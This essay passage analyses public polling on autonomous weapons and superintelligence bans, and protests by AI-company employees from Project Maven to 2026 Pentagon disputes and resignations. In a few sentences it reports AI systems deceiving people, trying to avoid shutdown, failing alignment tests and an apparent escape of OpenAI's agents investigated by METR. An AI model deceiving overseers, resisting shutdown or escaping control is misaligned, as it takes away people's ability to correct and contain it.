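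In 2018, 61 per cent of 18,795 adults surveyed opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons, 22 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were not sure, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019). Opposition had risen from 56 per cent in January 2017. It was still 61 per cent in Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries, with 21 per cent in favour and 17 per cent without an opinion. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents.

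The wording is fairly neutral, and Ipsos didn't change it, so the results are comparable over time. The samples are less representative in some of the countries that matter most. Ipsos warns that its respondents in China, India, Russia and several other countries were richer, better educated or more urban than the general population.

People can also dislike a weapon without wanting a treaty against it. In October 2019 the campaign had YouGov ask people in ten European countries whether their own country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Human Rights Watch, *Europe poll supports killer robots ban*, 2019). Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that 13 per cent said no and 14 per cent didn't know or wouldn't answer, which leaves about 73 per cent in favour. Support was highest in Ireland, at 81 per cent.

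Ipsos also gave opponents a list of reasons to choose from. In 2018 two thirds of them agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 per cent worried about technical failures. Only 21 per cent thought the weapons would be illegal. This fits Rosert and Sauer's advice to argue from human dignity instead of the law. However, people who tick a moral reason on a list may not have thought of it themselves.

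### Superintelligence: never, or not until it is safe

The Future of Life Institute published its American poll on 19 October 2025, three days before the Superintelligence Statement. The poll covered 2,000 adults, surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that companies intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They rated six benefits, such as ending disease, and six risks, such as human extinction.

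That is reasonably balanced, although few voters will ever read so much about superintelligence before forming a view. Asked how developers should proceed, they answered as follows:

- 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it.
- 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.
- 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning that they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
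- Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous, and the remaining 4 per cent or so were presumably unsure.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the breakdown of the first two groups; its publisher receives donations from the Institute. The Institute adds the two groups together for its headline figure of 64 per cent. That figure is a fair measure of support for the Statement, whose prohibition is also conditional, but it overstates support for a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because more than half of the 64 per cent would accept superintelligence if the right conditions were met.

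According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17 per cent of Americans said that AI that merely matches human experts should never be built, and 40 per cent said it should be built only once it was safe. Companies expect to build this kind of system first.

Max Tegmark claimed much more than these results support when he said, in the press release that Hardin wrote, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so his 95 per cent includes people who couldn't decide and about 11 per cent who were happy to leave superintelligence to normal business.

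The Institute also stresses that people who know more about AI want more caution. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72 per cent did not support superhuman AI, against 49 per cent of those who scored low. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes those things has more reason to be afraid, so the scoring partly creates the link between knowledge and caution. People who called themselves experts, or who used AI every day, were less cautious.

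ControlAI has used YouGov to poll the British public. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that in ControlAI's first poll, in October 2023, 60 per cent believed public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults, of whom 60 per cent supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 75 per cent supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, and 87 per cent wanted a safety regime for AI development. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) leaves out the exact questions and the share opposed, so readers can't tell how many of the other 40 per cent opposed a prohibition on smarter-than-human AI and how many had no opinion. It also doesn't distinguish a permanent prohibition from one that would end when the technology was safe.

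### Polls without a campaign sponsor

Pollsters with no campaign to support have found similar unease. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

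A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. Campaigners therefore did not create public concern by asking leading questions.

Campaigners may not have increased public concern much either. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The pause letter, the Superintelligence Statement and a bestselling book on extinction all came out during those years. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have changed public opinion more than anything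 campaigners have published since.

None of these questions is about a ban, and small changes in wording affect the answers. In one American survey from 2023, 49 per cent said AI development was too fast and 30 per cent thought the pace was fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in another, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72 per cent preferred slowing it down. An advocate could truthfully cite either the 49 or the 72 per cent as evidence of public support for slowing AI development.

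Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16 per cent chose that option in February 2026. Only 19 per cent called the pace about right and 2 per cent too slow, but 63 per cent still said too fast. The comparison with AP-NORC is rough because the polls were about seven months apart, but it suggests that support for fast development is softer than opposition to it.

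### What happens when the question changes

Polls had a legal purpose in the killer-robots campaign. The Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty settles a question. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would offend that conscience. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested the claim in a 2013 survey and found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons.

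Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then tested how firm this opposition was. Given no context, 48 per cent of his respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience. He told The Colgate Maroon-News, in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are building the weapons.

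Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only reasons to like the weapons. He hadn't told anyone that the weapons might malfunction or massacre civilians. She also thought the experiment measured when people set their conscience aside, not what their conscience told them. Horowitz replied that he expected hearing about the weapons' drawbacks to raise opposition, and that he had tested their benefits because her own survey had already shown that most people opposed them.

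Carpenter is right about the legal question, since people can believe that something is wrong and still be tempted by it. But Horowitz's finding matters more to a campaign, because governments hear arguments about troops and rivals when they decide on weapons, and an army that wants a weapon will raise the same considerations that his experiment added.

A later experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans, who read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria and chose whether the commander should use a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Among those given no information about errors, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Others read either that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents or that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to.

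The study gives the effects as odds ratios, which are easier to understand as percentages. Seven per cent is odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Equal risk roughly doubled the odds, and a small advantage for the autonomous drone multiplied them by another 10.24:

0.075 × 2.01 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55

Odds of 1.55 correspond to about 61 per cent. A modest improvement in accuracy therefore turned an almost unanimous preference against the killer robot into a majority for it. A larger advantage had little further effect, so a sizeable minority rejected the robot regardless of its accuracy. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 per cent of the time and a remote-controlled one 37 per cent. Much of the opposition seems to have rested on the belief that autonomous drones make more of these mistakes.

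This complicates the advice to campaign on dignity. Two thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos polls gave a moral reason, yet accuracy easily swayed people. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found only limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found similar reactions to the risk of error in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

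Science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons less than either side in Geneva assumed. Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young asked 1,000 Americans which films and television shows about killer robots they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons. The two reported in Good Authority that the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only people who watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

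No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how support for an AI pause changes when people hear about China or about medicines they might lose. The nearest evidence comes from *AI on the Battlefield?*, which surveyed 2,500 Americans. People who read that rivals or allies were already developing autonomous weapons became more supportive of building them, but their support for international cooperation to limit AI in war did not change. If people respond the same way on superintelligence, warnings about China would weaken support for an American pause but not for a treaty.

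An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that most messages about an arms race hardly changed people's views. But one message led to 27 per cent less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Ordinary polls that mention China offer campaigners some support. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, but "careful" is an easy word to agree with. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when voters were given a harder choice in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead. Neither poll tested support for a prohibition.

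People also value that lead when pollsters ask about it separately. In June 2026, 43 per cent of 3,488 Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that this belief grows stronger as people become more familiar with AI. Opponents of a ban can therefore appeal to the wish to lead, even if it doesn't yet outweigh the wish for safety.

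### Agreeing with a ban without voting for one

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. The usual precaution is to include statements that point in opposite directions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this for one of its measures but not the other. Its scale for slowing AI down averages three answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and one of the three statements opposes regulation, so the researchers reverse its score. Someone who strongly agreed with everything would get

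(7 + 7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 5

Unlike the scale for slowing down, the scale for banning advanced AI has no reverse-worded item. All three items begin with "I support", so someone who strongly agrees with every statement would get the maximum score of 7. Agreement bias therefore inflates apparent support for a ban more than for slowing down.

Some respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll seem to have supported incompatible policies. In total, 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. These add up to 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both, although developers can't develop slowly and pause at once. Some of these respondents may have meant that either would be better than the present race. Among people who work on AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported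 heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both.

Low public knowledge of AI adds to the problem. In March, only 14 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal about AI, and 19 per cent said they knew hardly anything. In an older British poll by Public First, 40 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence, and just 21 per cent thought it was a good idea. Someone who has just learned of this goal may answer sincerely but give a different answer next month. Horowitz used the term "non-attitudes" for such answers about autonomous weapons.

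Even a firm opinion may not affect how people vote. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 per cent said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24 per cent said blackouts and 21 per cent said job losses. The poll also found that 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. A politician can respond to these voters by making technology companies pay for their own power, without mentioning superintelligence.

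Some polls also suggest that the public wants something different. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, concludes that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop" and wants AI built for its benefit. Diffusion, like ControlAI, chose its own questions, so this doesn't refute ControlAI's 60 per cent. Many of the same people might plausibly tell one pollster that they want smarter-than-human AI prohibited and another that they want AI to serve them better.

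### From polls to policy

If public opinion drove policy on killer robots, the governments whose citizens most opposed the weapons should have worked hardest for a treaty. The 2018 Ipsos results provide a rough test of this.

| Country | Opposed | In favour | What its government or industry did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% | A Turkish firm built the Kargu drone |
| Mexico | 64% | 28% | Proposed a draft protocol in 2026 |
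| Belgium | 63% | 17% | Proposed a draft protocol in 2026 |
| Russia | 59% | 18% | Blocked stronger wording in 2026 |
| Britain | 54% | 21% | Helped block progress in 2021 |
| United States | 52% | 24% | Opposed binding rules in 2026 |
| Brazil | 46% | 36% | Proposed a draft protocol in 2026 |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | Opposed binding rules in 2026 |
| India | 37% | 50% | Helped block progress in 2021 |

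Public opinion only loosely matched government positions. Indians and Israelis were the least opposed to autonomous weapons, and their governments resisted new law, as one would expect. But Brazil sponsored the draft protocol although its people were less opposed to the weapons than Russians or Americans. Austria, the only EU country to back a ban in early 2020, wasn't in any of the campaign's polls from 2018 to 2021. Whether a country had such weapons, or expected to need them, seems to predict its position better than its citizens' answers to Ipsos do.

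According to Stop Killer Robots, by early 2021 majorities opposed the weapons in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel, the five countries it considered most active in developing them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reported the results and noted that talks were stalled because CCW members had failed even to agree on a programme of work. In 2019 YouGov surveyed voters in ten European countries, none of whose governments was then working for new international law. Two of them, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven sponsors of the 2026 protocol. The poll may have helped campaigners there, but the protocol came seven years later, after a war in Ukraine had brought autonomous weapons much closer to Europe.

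The polls' clearest diplomatic use was in the argument about public conscience. *Algorithmic Aversion?* records that campaigners and sympathetic governments cited public opposition as a main reason for a ban and linked it to the Martens Clause. But in 2026 experts cut the reference to ethical considerations from their text, which was the part the polls supported best.

Among polls on superintelligence, ControlAI's British poll of January 2025 is the easiest to link to action in a parliament. BGR reported that ControlAI released it with a statement by 16 lawmakers from both major parties. The lawmakers asked for regulation aimed at superintelligence, whereas 60 per cent of respondents supported prohibiting it. Many more parliamentarians later signed a similar request from ControlAI, and Alex Sobel's bill for an outright ban followed in September 2026. The lawmakers could cite the poll to anyone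 who called the cause eccentric. It is harder to say that they joined because of it, since ControlAI was also briefing them in person and getting constituents to write to them.

Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but in office it put growth first and chose a lighter approach. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, contrasted this with research showing that the public wanted stricter, binding rules, and made the same criticism of the European Union. Public support and a manifesto commitment were not enough to secure regulation. NatCen found that 72 per cent of British adults favoured laws regulating AI, but ministers probably judged that few would change their vote over it.

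American politicians can counter such majorities with the fear of falling behind China, which has become a powerful argument against regulation in both parties, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". But in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of respondents thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control. Although 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, Donald Trump resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

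The midterm elections of November 2026 were a poor test of whether voters would punish this. A month before the vote, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that data centres were prominent in some major races, but that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters who wanted superintelligence banned therefore could not express that simply by choosing a party. A candidate's success in a district where voters were angry about electricity bills does not count as support for a ban either. A better test would be a race in which the candidates disagreed about superintelligence itself and voters knew it, but there is no clear example so far.

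## Can technology workers supply the pressure? From Project Maven to the frontier lab letters

AI companies' own engineers could stop the work by refusing to do it, whereas voters can only press a government to restrain the companies. Weapons campaigns have rarely had such allies. Doctors and diplomats spoke out against blinding lasers, but there is little record of the engineers who designed them doing the same. The main exception is the atomic bomb. In July 1945, seventy scientists on the project signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms, though he probably never saw the petition.

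Employees of AI companies have protested more often. Some have tried to make their employer turn down a customer, some have warned the public, and some have asked the government for laws that would bind their own company.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a Pentagon contract for Project Maven through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Companies in the programme would build software to help analysts search video from the military's 1,100 drones and aim strikes against Islamic State. Reporters revealed Google's role in March 2018. By April about 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty at its parent company, Alphabet, had signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*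 (2018). About a dozen employees resigned.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would still work on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to turn down other military AI projects. A week later Google published a set of AI principles. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the company promised not to build weapons, or anything else meant mainly to injure people or directly help others to do so. The protesters got less than they had asked for, but they changed the policy of one of the world's largest companies in about three months.

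The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tried to build on this. It welcomed Google's pledge and pressed the company to publicly endorse a treaty, according to Castelino (2018) in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, but there is no sign that Google did so. More than 90 academics, some of whom had testified at the UN about autonomous weapons, had already asked Google to leave Maven and support a treaty, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law.

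Leaving Maven cost Google little. Executives had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. American chemical companies could likewise spare the income from chemical weapons by the time they turned against them.

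The Pentagon found other suppliers. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the data company Palantir as the main one, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. Both may be right, since Maven covers several kinds of work. By May 2025 Palantir's contract could pay it more than $1 billion. In 2026 Maven's software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The programme also became harder for outsiders to follow because, according to a book review in Lawfare, the government exempted it from freedom-of-information requests not long after the 2018 controversy.

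Google dropped its pledge on 4 February 2025, weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The company said it needed to support the national security of democracies. Google could withdraw the pledge in a day because it existed only in the company's own principles, and nobody outside could enforce it.

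### Refusing the Pentagon in 2026

By then Anthropic was supplying the language model in Maven's software. When the company fell out with the Department of War in early 2026, it objected to the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight, but not to helping soldiers choose targets.

In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

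That day employees of rivals Google and OpenAI were signing a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" by refusing the same two uses. The employees wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted about 200 signatures on the first evening. Within two weeks there were nearly 900. The organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company, verified each signature but let people stay anonymous. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same red lines, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

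OpenAI's common front with Anthropic lasted about a day. Sam Altman said his company shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026), but OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned, saying that the two issues "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also cancelling their subscriptions at the time, so his reversal can't be credited to staff pressure alone.

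Google followed in the spring, letting the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked. The number later reached about 1,000, or half a per cent of Alphabet's workforce, compared with nearly five per cent in 2018, and this time management conceded nothing. The contract says that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "Shameful".

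Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave the same reporter several reasons why staff had less influence. Layoffs had made people afraid for their jobs, and managers thought AI might replace engineers. After Maven the company had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues didn't know about the contract, or even about the letter. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms.

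After Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared it a risk to the military supply chain, a label that the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in business. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting its legal challenge. In August a judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and struck down one of two designations. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unless Anthropic wins a further appeal, the government can lawfully cut off an AI company's military business, including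 sales through other contractors, if the company insists on its own red lines.

### Warning the public

People who want to warn the public don't need their employer to agree, but they may need its permission to speak. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four promises:

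- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed

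The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling the company reckless but offering few details. That was true, but the group was objecting to confidentiality agreements, which limit what employees can disclose.

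In a partial concession shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI had dropped agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to sign such an agreement even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached far more people. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven social media posts, he announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but made no specific demand. The posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later (Kanchwala,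 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so it is hard to call his resignation a marketing stunt.

Anthropic hardly disputed what Coxon said. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published his proposal for pacing. Whistleblowers usually embarrass a company by revealing something it denies, but Anthropic's leaders had been talking about the danger for years. Coxon mostly added proof that someone inside took it seriously enough to leave. That was enough to bring PauseAI tens of thousands of sign-ups. Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce his bill, although he had already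 been working on AI for months.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned soon afterwards with a more specific complaint. In an essay for *The Atlantic* he called the company's culture "broken" and said it was not "nearly careful enough", as reported in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its practices. It had already paused some training that autumn because of its own incidents, so it is hard to say whether the essay changed anything.

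### Asking the government to bind the company

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They reasoned that a company that slows down alone may fall behind, while a law can hold back all companies at once. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171.

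The signatories' request was cautious. They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, though ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and other reports presented this as a demand to slow it. They didn't say when anyone should use those tools, and they didn't promise to do anything themselves if the government refused. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Since Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, the company's engineers were unlikely to get into trouble for signing too.

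Supporting the Sanders–Casar bill was bolder, since the bill would make building superintelligence a crime. Fortune named two current employees who endorsed it, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cerón Uribe said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune mentioned others but didn't give a number.

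| Action | People | What they risked | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 | Managers' displeasure; about a dozen gave up their jobs | Google left Maven, but its weapons pledge ended in 2025 |
| Right to warn, 2024 | 13, six of them anonymous | Shares, careers, legal action | Some protection under a later California law |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 900, some anonymous | Managers' displeasure | OpenAI and Google made deals anyway |
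| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 | Very little | Support from chief executives, no law |
| Endorsing the bill, 2026 | At least two, by name | Their prospects in the industry | No sign of a vote |
| Coxon and Robinson, 2026 | Two | Jobs, and Coxon's unvested shares | Wide attention, more recruits for PauseAI |

In 2026 the statement that was least risky to sign attracted the most signatures. Legislators can still use it as evidence that concern is common inside the companies, but it doesn't show how many signatories would give anything up.

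### When a refusal has force

Workers who refuse to work on a project have the most power when their skills are scarce, their employer or its customer can't easily find a substitute, they can afford to leave, and the law protects them from dismissal. In 2018 Google's engineers were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs, so they were able to change what Google did, but the Pentagon could still buy similar work elsewhere. This would be an even bigger weakness in a campaign against superintelligence, because a system that nobody can control would be just as dangerous if a rival built it.

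For a few months in 2026, the Pentagon had no quick substitute for Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", because integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model, and three competitors soon agreed to supply theirs. Anthropic's refusal therefore put pressure on the Pentagon, but it also led the Pentagon to seek other suppliers.

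A joint refusal by staff at every leading company would be harder for the companies to work around. If several hundred of the best of their roughly 5,000 researchers stopped working on automated AI research at once, nobody could replace them quickly. The companies might find it harder than their staff to act together. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that companies agreeing to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust law.

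AI is making some of these skills less scarce. It now writes most of the leading labs' code, and CSIS notes that many technology companies report the same. When a programmer leaves, the company can give more of the work to AI agents, so ordinary programmers have probably lost much of their bargaining power. It is less clear whether the researchers who choose experiments and know why a training run is failing have lost theirs. If one of them directs dozens of agents, a resignation could delay more work than it would have in 2018. But *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may be close to automating this research as well. Researchers who want to use their bargaining power to oppose that would have to do so before it happens.

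Shares can make it easier or harder for employees to leave. An employee who can sell vested shares can live for years without a salary, which few factory workers could do. Unvested shares make leaving harder, because employees who resign or are dismissed usually lose them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That gives staff a strong reason to stay until they can sell, but more of them may be able to afford to leave afterwards. Shares also give employees a financial interest in continuing the race, since a ban on superintelligence could wipe out much of their wealth. Senior scientists, who would be the hardest to replace, probably have the most to lose. Companies can also use shares to recruit replacements for employees who leave.

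Workers who protest have little legal protection. American employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, and in 2024 Google fired dozens after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. A 2025 California law protects frontier AI employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report catastrophic risks to the authorities or inside the company. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who trained models, and it doesn't protect people who go to the press. California also forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control their workers' politics, so endorsing a bill is probably safer than leaking a document. AI agents make it easier for a company to dismiss workers, since they can take over some of the work, and workers who are dismissed can lose their unvested shares.

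### Staying or leaving

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He says he doesn't judge people who stay, and admits that for years he played down the danger so that he could continue the research he loved. His best argument is that safety work inside a company doesn't slow the race enough and sometimes serves the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Robinson's old job fits this description fairly well, since a launch needed a safety report to look responsible.

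Bengio also quotes Coxon on the fatalism inside the labs, where people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If everyone reasons like that, a company can employ hundreds of frightened people and never slow down. Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, but he thinks there is useful work elsewhere. He has an interest here, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that stays under human control. He says it needs "people like you", and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, so it can offer some of them jobs.

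People who stay at the labs can argue that someone else would do the work if they left. Benton describes former colleagues who believe that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. Insiders can also sometimes stop a release. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests, and it needed staff to design and run those tests. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, but he has stayed at Anthropic.

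Whether resigning helps depends partly on the person's job. Coxon's work at Anthropic made its models more capable, so the usual reason for safety staff to stay hardly applied to him. If a safety researcher leaves, the next model may come out just as soon but with less testing. The number of people who leave together also matters. One person's replacement may well be less careful, but if most of the safety staff resigned in the same week, the company couldn't quickly replace them, and customers and regulators would want to know why. Bengio wrote to all of them at once but proposed no date or minimum number for resigning together, so each reader still has to decide alone.

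Neither side can prove its case from public evidence. An outsider judging whether safety staff should stay would need to compare the releases they have stopped or improved with those they have only helped to ship, and companies rarely disclose enough for that. Benton chose to join METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems, because he doubts there will be political will to slow AI down while the public can't see what the labs are doing. METR has already investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, but what it can learn still depends largely on what the companies let it see.
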